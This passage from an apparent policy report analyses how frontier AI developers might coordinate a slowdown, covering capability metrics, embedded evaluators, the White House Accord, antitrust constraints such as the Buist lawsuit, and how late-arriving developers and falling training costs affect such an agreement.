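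Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves this. Both models need about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested developers might have to use bits per byte as a measure. Changing how text is split into tokens may even affect comparisons within one company. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not fully account for its switch to a new way of splitting text with GPT-4o.

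Measuring in bits per byte still leaves the question of which text to use. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code, because they may have trained on similar code and documents from the company. Models trained mostly on other kinds of text might look less capable than they are. And OpenAI can hardly publish the test sample, since that would reveal its code and let rivals train on it.

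So far one other developer has reported a comparable score. Suleyman said that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, roughly level with the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores can be compared because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its data, which Suleyman called a special case.

Anthropic's capability index is also a private measure. The company adapted Epoch AI's public index and added many internal tests, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI proposed a scale based on its own code, and Anthropic responded with one based largely on its own tests. Neither company can expect a rival to accept a limit that only the company proposing it can calculate.

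Checking gets harder as the group grows. If each developer had its own test text and wanted to see how every other member's model performed on it, two developers would need two cross-checks, five would need 20 and nine would need 72. A neutral body with one secret text would need only nine measurements for nine developers. But it would have to run the models in their state straight after pretraining, which companies rarely let outsiders do. Each new member would also have to trust the body and accept its choice of text.

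thezvi suggests a simpler start, in which each company publishes how its own scores have changed over time. An agreement could use this information to limit how much any member improves in a year, without comparing members at all. Every newcomer would then add just one more curve. The drawback is that equal rates of improvement would keep the followers behind the leaders for as long as the agreement lasted, so this would suit OpenAI and Anthropic better than Meta or Moonshot.

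Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right, developers would do better to agree on things an inspector can observe, such as who watches a test, how long a company waits and how well it isolates a model.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see models and experiments that a company hasn't made public. This matters because a limit that covered only released models would miss the most capable ones. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi adds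 that someone who could see only the public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access. In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

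Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a broad view, which makes it more likely to notice something nobody asked it to look for. OpenAI's brings in more kinds of expertise and depends less on any one evaluator's judgement, but a problem could be missed because none of the four sets of questions covers it. Delay also matters more under an agreement than in ordinary research, because a company that breaks a rule in March has six months to benefit if the other members don't hear about it until September.

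METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026, shows how much redaction can hide. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

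Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. Any agreement between competitors will have this problem, and it will be worse with more competitors because more of them could learn from a leak. To enforce the agreement, however, members need to know only whether each company complied, and they don't need to see the evidence. An agreement could therefore let a company redact technical details but forbid it to redact or delay the evaluator's finding on whether it complied.

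METR works inside both companies, so it is close to being the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett described, but it would also need the right to warn one company when it finds a dangerous ability at the other. If every member relied on METR, a single mistake by METR could mislead them all. There may also be too few qualified people. If nine developers each needed six embedded staff, they would need 54 people who understand frontier research and have no financial interest in the result.

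### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest support among the leading American developers of any current set of terms. All five signed it, along with Nvidia. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the details. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. The internal team should make sure problems get fixed, and the board committee receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors.

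The layers check each other, but all depend on controls the company designs. An auditor can confirm that these controls work as intended without showing that they are strict enough, so a company could pass its audit with a rule that allows experiments its rivals would consider reckless.

The text has no legal force and states only what companies "should" do, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Companies may therefore prefer an auditor that asks fewer questions. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor calls for rules that would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

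The Standard lists the deadlines that officials and the six companies set on 3 December:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- **Also by 31 January**, each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

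These dates make the Accord easier to judge. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor has seen anything important, because the companies haven't promised to publish the reports.

Another company could join the Accord without creating much work for the existing six, since each company is responsible for its own controls and nobody has to compare them. But for the same reason, the six would learn little from its membership about how carefully it runs its experiments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Yet Microsoft has since given its rivals a perplexity score they can compare with OpenAI's, something the Accord doesn't require any company to do.

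Hiscott and Hendrycks think the Accord's commitments go little further than what the companies had already promised. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success. thezvi describes it as real but small progress in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*.

The most useful term may be the promise to meet regularly and set common standards. In the laboratory, groups of four to eight cooperated far more when they could talk before each decision, and regular meetings could let six companies talk in a similar way. Altman has already suggested that they discuss perplexity under the Accord, though competition law may not let them agree on a limit. The government will also be able to say what it wants through a federal task force announced on 4 October, which will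 report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means around the start of February, just after the Accord's last deadlines.

### How the terms compare

An organiser choosing among these terms has to weigh how directly each one addresses the danger against how easily somebody can check it.

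| Term | What somebody must measure | Who could check | Extra work when a developer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When a model was ready and when research use began | An evaluator with access to internal records | One more set of records |
| Pause after a failed test | Whether a model failed, and which others are similar | A shared auditor | More tests, and more pauses for everyone |
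| Perplexity limit | How well the pretrained model predicts a secret text | A neutral body with access to unreleased models | One more measurement, and agreement on the text |
| Capability limit | Scores of the finished model on many tests | An outside testing organisation | One more full set of tests |
| Safety case before a large training run | Whether the argument is convincing | Expert reviewers | One more argument to judge for each run |
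| Accord's controls | Whether the company's own controls work | An auditor hired by the company | Very little for the other members |

For five or six developers, a waiting period checked by embedded evaluators looks like the best first term. It requires little measurement, although the members still have to define which new models are advanced enough to trigger it. A perplexity or capability limit could restrain progress more, and the members could spend the first months of the agreement collecting comparable figures before they set one. If they wait until everyone accepts a perfect scale, they will probably never agree on any terms.

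### Signs that an agreement is only nominal

Companies can sign an impressive document and carry on as before. Four omissions are warning signs:

- **No threshold.** The text tells developers to be careful but doesn't specify a result, score or event that would make them stop.
- **No outside access.** Only the company can see whether it has complied, or it can prevent an evaluator from publishing the answer.
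- **No consequence.** A developer that breaks its promise loses no money, customers, chips or rights under the agreement.
- **No date.** Members can say indefinitely that they are still working on it.

By these tests, most of the arrangements of late 2026 are incomplete.

| | Threshold | Outside access | Consequence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Promised, but each company hires its own auditor | None beyond reputation | 31 December and 31 January |
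| OpenAI's proposed limits | Proposed, without a number | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None | Yes, with redactions | Bad publicity | Already in place |
| Coordinated pausing, with a shared auditor | A failed test, still to be defined | Yes | Everyone pauses after a failure, but no stated penalty for refusing | None |

The Accord would gain most from a common threshold. Its signatories already have to hire auditors and meet deadlines, but the auditors have no common threshold to check them against. Even a modest one, such as a 14-day wait before using a new leading model for AI research, would let auditors report which company had broken which rule. Penalties could come later, since they depend on being able to identify a breach.

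## Staying within competition law

If all the key developers promise to slow down, customers who want a better model can't turn to another developer. That makes the promise effective but also makes it look like a deal between rivals to hold back their products, which competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists to prevent.

Suppose four developers agree to delay their next models by six months. In a market of twenty equally good developers, customers can turn to the other sixteen, so the agreement hardly hurts customers or slows AI. If those four are the whole market, everyone waits six months for the next models.

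US regulators measure concentration with an index that equals 10,000 divided by the effective number of companies. Twenty companies of equal size score 500. The five large American AI developers score about 2,200 if their chips are used as a proxy for market share. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

### How a US court would approach a slowdown

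Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so a court first asks whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down on its own is safe, even if its rivals do the same. But an agreement doesn't have to be signed or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to restrict cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew the others had received the same request and went along with it. An essay that asks rivals to slow down together, followed by friendly replies within a day, is uncomfortably similar. But the distributors carried out specific terms, whereas Amodei's essay set no pace for anyone to follow.

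The next step is to classify the agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing a justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause has that form because developers agree to stop developing and releasing products.

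Market power matters only under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition. This is easier to show against four leading developers than against four small ones out of twenty. Under the per se rule, a group of twenty minor developers could lose as surely as the four leaders.

Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. Developers would probably do better to argue that a containment standard benefits competition by giving customers a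 product they can trust.

Courts have some reason to be suspicious when rivals agree on the pace of a technology, because they can also slow down the part that protects the public. In 1969 the US government sued the four main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay devices that cut pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

Suppose a court found that an agreed slowdown had violated antitrust law and cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. The damages would be $240 million, which the Clayton Act triples to $720 million when private parties sue. Each company is liable for the whole amount and can't sue the others for a share, so a developer with 1% of the customers could end up owing all of it. That gives small companies a good reason to stay out of a twenty-member agreement.

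Felstead applies competition law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, but a formal agreement risks being ruled illegal per se. If each company instead signs its own contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal duty to pause largely removes the problem. Commitment, verification and penalties make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

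### The suit against four developers

Felstead published this analysis in June 2026. On 18 September, four consumers brought a test case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less, and they are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

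Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs' case rests on executives' public statements and press reports, and that they have no leaked emails. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs say Amodei's essay of 12 September was the proposal, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. They also treat Amodei's request for a legal waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

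The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

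The weakest part of the case is probably the agreement. Musk wrote three words of approval, and Altman committed only to admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow anything down. The plaintiffs also have to show that models are worse than they would otherwise have been. Anthropic's delay to its next training run might help them, but they say that a decision Anthropic made alone is lawful.

So far the court has dealt with procedure and has not decided whether the four companies broke the law. SpaceX's AI division tried to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the division separate its case from the others' (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

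### Whether developers need a waiver

In his essay, Amodei said it would help if the US government mediated between the companies, and that if it didn't, it would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and that those talks needed no waiver.

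Altman can be right that companies may compare containment methods today even if Amodei is also right that they may not agree to limit the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss such limits. Lehane's talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable).

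The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts said existing law already allows coordination to prevent a catastrophe. They pointed to a statement in which the US antitrust agencies approved of companies sharing information about cybersecurity. That statement supports an agreement to share incident reports, but gives much less support to a promise to train smaller models, which would limit companies' output in a way that warning a rival about a security flaw does not.

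Companies may still avoid lawful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit such testing of unreleased models. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice to test only released models equally well, so this is weak evidence that antitrust law holds companies back.

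US officials have not encouraged companies to expect an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He called this his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the policy. At the end of that month, the FTC revealed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the investigation concerns disclosure and containment failures, not an agreement to slow down.

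The FTC and the Justice Department had been more open to cooperation in February, when they asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for safe harbours covering joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead would like the agencies to explain in the guidance when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. That would help developers' lawyers considerably, although agency guidance doesn't bind a court.

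### The main difference in Europe

EU law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", which fits a slowdown fairly well. But any agreement can in principle be exempt if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

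Two cases show how much the benefit to consumers matters. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making or importing their least efficient models. The makers accounted for nearly all European sales, but the agreement lowered customers' electricity bills. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement to withhold poorly contained models looks more like the washing-machine agreement. A general limit on capability would be harder to defend, particularly if it covered every leading developer.

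Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that no European authority grants waivers like the one Amodei wants. Companies there have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions for an exemption. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but national courts don't have to follow it. EU law also covers agreements made elsewhere that affect European customers, so American developers need to consider it too.

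### Lawful routes with four firms and with twenty

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), written well before these disputes, surveys ways AI companies might cooperate and how to structure each one to comply with competition law. Its examples include exchanging information, setting standards, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to building AGI and help it instead. Treating each kind of cooperation separately is still sensible, because one illegal promise can taint the harmless parts of a package.

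Developers could publish their past perplexity scores with little legal risk. Privately telling each other when they plan to start their next training runs would be much riskier, since rivals could use the dates to coordinate. A company that decides on its own to wait 14 days before using a new model for research is legally safe. An agreement between companies to wait would limit their research, though a short wait tied to specific tests is easier to justify than a cap on capability.

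| Route | Who could still bring an antitrust case | With four firms | With twenty firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commitments | Anyone who can show a hidden agreement | Each can watch the other three, but matching moves attract suspicion | Agreement is harder to allege, and so is restraint to sustain |
| Standards body | Agencies, states and customers | Fast, but looks like a leaders' club | More open, but slower, and a faction can pack the vote |
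| Advance review by an agency | States and customers | One request can describe the whole plan | One request can still do, but new members or terms may require another |
| Statutory exemption | Nobody, if the conduct is within its terms | The four still have to agree | The twenty still have to agree, and more can free ride |
| Government mandate | Nobody, for doing what the law requires | One refusal can't block it | One refusal can't block it, but inspections cost more |

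**Independent commitments** are available now, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators began this way. But developers have to do without the private bargaining that helped groups of four so much in the laboratory. Wording also matters, because the FTC has acted against companies for publicly inviting rivals to collude, even when nobody accepted. "We will wait 14 days" is a company's own policy, while "we will wait if you do" is closer to an offer.

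**A standards body** can set rules for isolating models or reporting incidents, and courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to share information about rivals that copy their models. A large membership does not by itself protect a body's members from antitrust liability. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring filled a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity. A body for AI safety would need outside experts and balanced voting. Altman has reportedly told staff that such a body should not depend on the US government to lead it, according to Business Today, but companies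 that exclude the government give up some legal protection.

**Advance review** means describing a plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it doesn't intend to challenge the plan. In 2020 it gave this reply to six drug companies that wanted to share information about manufacturing COVID-19 treatments. The reply wouldn't prevent a suit like *Buist*, because private plaintiffs and state governments can decide for themselves whether to sue.

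**A statutory exemption** would stop such suits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By September it was reportedly part of the annual defence bill. It would protect companies that share warnings, but apparently not companies that agree to slow down together. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might cover more. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies in 2020. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI, and the administration would have to support one.

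**A government mandate** removes the need for an agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective way to pace AI, because it binds those unwilling to cooperate. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his proposals of 30 November would let the government block training when a model's capabilities advance faster than its safeguards. The companies can lobby for such a law together, since US antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.

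Companies that coordinate with official encouragement but no legal mandate can still break competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court denied immunity to oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, despite their argument that federal officials had known and approved. The White House Accord is voluntary too, so a presidential signature wouldn't protect its six members if they used their meetings to agree on a speed limit.

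Four developers can therefore start with their own waiting periods and a shared containment standard, while they ask Congress for an exemption that lets them agree on anything that limits capability. An exemption would help twenty developers much less, because they would still have to persuade each other. They would do better to ask for a mandate from the start.

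## Keeping an agreement as new developers arrive

New competitors did more damage to price-fixing cartels than cheating did, and an AI agreement would face the same problem. An entrant is a developer that reaches the leading group after the others have made their agreement. If an entrant joins, the members have another party to bargain with and monitor. If it refuses and does what the members have agreed not to do, their restraint may achieve nothing.

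The prospect of new developers can weaken an agreement before any arrive. In the earlier slowdown example, five developers could keep the agreement if each gave the next period's payoff a weight of at least 0.57. Suppose a period is a year, a company values a dollar next year at 83 cents, and each year a new developer might arrive and make the agreement pointless. The weight is then 0.83 times the chance that no such developer arrives, so the agreement holds only if the yearly chance of one arriving is below about 31%.

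### What newcomers can learn from the leaders

A newcomer doesn't have to repeat all of the leaders' work, because it already knows that their results are possible and can often find out how the leaders got them.

Published methods help new developers less than they used to. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 described the model's design, data and algorithms, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost none of this information. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. But Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that a less open organisation can find it harder to recruit.

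Some employees leave to start their own companies, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. A slowdown could produce more such companies, because researchers who think the slowdown is a mistake may prefer to work for a developer that hasn't signed. Employers can't do much about this in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from joining or founding a competitor.

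Open-weight models give a newcomer a starting point that somebody else paid for. The newcomer can also buy access to closed models and learn from them through distillation. A government or criminal group could instead steal a leading model's weights.

### How fast the cost of today's frontier falls

The cost of training a model as good as today's best falls for two reasons: chips get cheaper for the work they do, and better methods need less computing. If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year, and methods need a times less of it, then after t years

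cost = today's cost / (h × a)ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts h at 1.49. The value of a is much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 6. They compared large and small models from the same family to learn how much capability extra computing buys, and attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods. But they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, which gave values of roughly 4, 5 and 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50.

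Other estimates fall on both sides. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that put the gain at about threefold or fourfold a year. A forum post from December 2025, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, gets a much higher figure by measuring something slightly different. It measures how much less computing later models needed to match the first model to reach a given score. The typical gain was 16-fold a year by one method of averaging and about 60-fold by another. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

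For entrants, the speed of catching up is the more relevant measure because it includes what they gain from distillation and from knowing what works. In one of the post's examples, an Alibaba model outperformed another that the company had released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much computing to train. But a critic in the comments argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. A reasonable guess for the speed of catching up seems to be between 6 and 20.

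The table assumes that a model as good as today's best costs $1 billion to train.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $224 million | $50 million | 18 months |
| 6-fold | $112 million | $13 million | 13 months |
| 20-fold | $34 million | $1 million | 8 months |

These figures cover only the final training run. A newcomer also has to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, so its total costs would be higher and might fall more slowly. If methods didn't improve at all, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the run would still cost about $450 million after two years.

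### Why cheaper training need not add key developers

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money. A newcomer can therefore match last year's best model without getting any closer to the leader.

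The leaders also spend more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a run today and raises its spending at that rate, while a follower keeps spending $100 million. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods, and better methods alone give a sixfold gain each year. The follower can match today's best model in 13 months, but by then the leader is spending $3.7 billion on a run. The follower's lag grows from 8 months today to 12 months after one year and 17 months after two.

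Joining the leading developers now takes a lot of money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. A newcomer can rent computing instead, but that is also very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The leaders can also keep their best methods secret and use their best models to speed up research. The number of developers that can afford to match last year's best models could therefore grow quickly while the number at today's frontier stays at five or six.

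The performance effect protects less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A containment rule would therefore need to cover more developers every year, even if no newcomer threatened the leaders' position.

The leaders could use their head start to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this won't work everywhere. In biology, a somewhat weaker model might design a toxic agent that even a better model can't easily find a cure for.

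### How restraint brings followers closer

Pilz and colleagues say the leaders do lose their advantage at a "performance ceiling", where spending more gains almost nothing. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and cheaper training then mainly helped everyone else catch up.

Developers that agreed to limit capability would face a similar ceiling. They would give up the performance effect, while outsiders would still benefit from the access effect. In the example with the $1 billion leader, the follower spending $100 million a run never catches up if the leader keeps advancing, but catches up in 13 months if the leader stops at today's level. If the follower also increased its spending 3.5-fold a year, it would catch up in eight months, which is the length of the leader's lead.

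A limit on computing power would let followers catch up more slowly. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year without extra computing. Members that froze the size of their training runs would therefore continue at a little over half speed. If outsiders continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last about 13 months. The estimate for methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the lead might last from seven months to more than five years.

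Restraint could also help followers in other ways. If members rent fewer chips, cloud companies have more to offer outsiders, perhaps at lower prices. Investors who want faster progress may move their money to a developer that hasn't signed. But followers that rely on copying would have less to copy, which is why a nine-month lead could allow a halt of up to 18 months in the earlier example.

Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. During a long pause, more developers would acquire it, and preventing that might take worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power. A short pause could end before that happened, so its members would have much less need to plan for new developers.

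### Growing from a small group

Members can decide how to admit a new developer, though not when one reaches the frontier. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) tested whether gradual admission helps. Groups of twelve students played the game described earlier, in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and the group does only as well as its lowest effort allows.

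Some groups had all twelve players from the start. Others started as pairs, played several rounds, and then usually added one player at a time on a schedule that everybody knew. In most of the growing groups, newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round.

| How the group started | Groups | Lowest effort with twelve players |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve at once | 5 | Fell to 1 in every group |
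| As a pair, with newcomers shown the history | 9 | Stayed at 7 in three groups and at 3 or 5 in two; fell to 1 in four |
| As a pair, with newcomers not shown the history | 3 | Fell to 1 in every group |

Four of the five successful groups slipped in the last round or two, which often happens when players know a game is ending. Even the four groups that failed despite sharing their history stayed above the lowest effort until they had at least nine members. This is encouraging for AI, where a long slowdown might need five to nine developers. However, there were few groups, and the advantage of growing gradually was only weakly significant when each group was treated as a single observation.

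Weber also reports a related experiment in which players acting as managers decided how fast to add members to their groups. All four added them too quickly at first, and effort fell. Two started again and grew more slowly, and their groups reached twelve members with a lowest effort of 6 in one and 7 in the other. In another group Weber describes, effort dropped by one whenever somebody joined, and the players came to expect it. If the first AI developer to join gets an exemption, later entrants and the founders may come to expect the same.

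Groups may even manage their own growth. In a similar game, Yang, Xu and colleagues let groups merge and members leave (*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, 2017). Large, efficient groups formed in most of the communities they studied. The small groups at their core seemed to establish a norm of full effort, along with trust that nobody would panic if effort occasionally dropped.

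Nobody gains by cheating in Weber's game, so it is a better model of a shared security standard than of a slowdown. The result suggests starting a standard with a few careful developers, letting them establish a good record, and then showing that record to each newcomer. Published findings on who complied would provide the record, but heavily redacted ones might leave a newcomer as uncertain as the players who hadn't seen the history.

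In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) gave similar advice about international agreements. After examining the standards for admitting states and the order and speed of admission, they argued for starting with committed members and admitting others later. Gradual growth protected members' confidence in each other in Weber's experiment, and in agreements between states or companies it can also keep the terms from being weakened.

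Suppose five developers want to wait 90, 80, 40, 30 and 20 days before using a new model for AI research. If all five decide by majority vote, they settle on 40 days, because three of them oppose anything longer. If the two that want the longest waits start alone, they can agree on 80 days and invite the others to join on those terms.

The founders also need a rule that protects the 80-day wait. Under simple majority voting, the fifth developer's arrival creates a majority for going back to 40 days. If any change needs four votes out of five, the wait stays at 80. The European Union protects its founders' work similarly by requiring countries to accept existing EU law before they join.

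The other three developers won't accept 80 days unless membership is worth it to them, perhaps because it brings access to safety tools or to customers who insist on it. If a one-year slowdown started with two committed developers, several others would be free to overtake them. Adding members gradually therefore works better for waiting periods, containment rules and security standards than for a long halt.

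### Tools for handling entrants

An organiser has four main ways to deal with a developer that arrives late. The first two make joining easier or more attractive, and the other two can restrain a developer that refuses to join.

| Tool | What it costs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Staff to assess each newcomer, and time before it becomes a full member | Founders can use them to keep out competitors |
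| Help with compliance | Evaluators, security tools and money for poorer members | It subsidises rivals and may improve their products |
| Control of chips and cloud services | Lost sales, customer checks and inspections | Outsiders smuggle chips or build their own |
| Licensing | A skilled regulator, and delays to training runs | It favours companies that can afford lawyers, and stops at the border |

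**Entry conditions** work best if the members write them before they know who will apply. For example, the agreement could require any developer less than six months behind the frontier to admit an evaluator and show three months of compliance before it gets access to the others' incident reports. The founders should have to meet the same conditions. But a newcomer can stay out, so the conditions have force only if membership is valuable.

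**Help with compliance** would be cheap compared with what the leaders already spend. If a newcomer needed $20 million a year for evaluators and security, that would equal less than five hours of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, because its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Members of an AI agreement would have more reason to hesitate to help, because safety tools can also improve a rival's product. They could start by paying for evaluators and secure test environments, which add little to a product.

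**Control of chips and cloud services** can affect even developers that don't want to join an agreement. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and be ready to shut down models that cause harm. Cloud companies have refused customers before. For example, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

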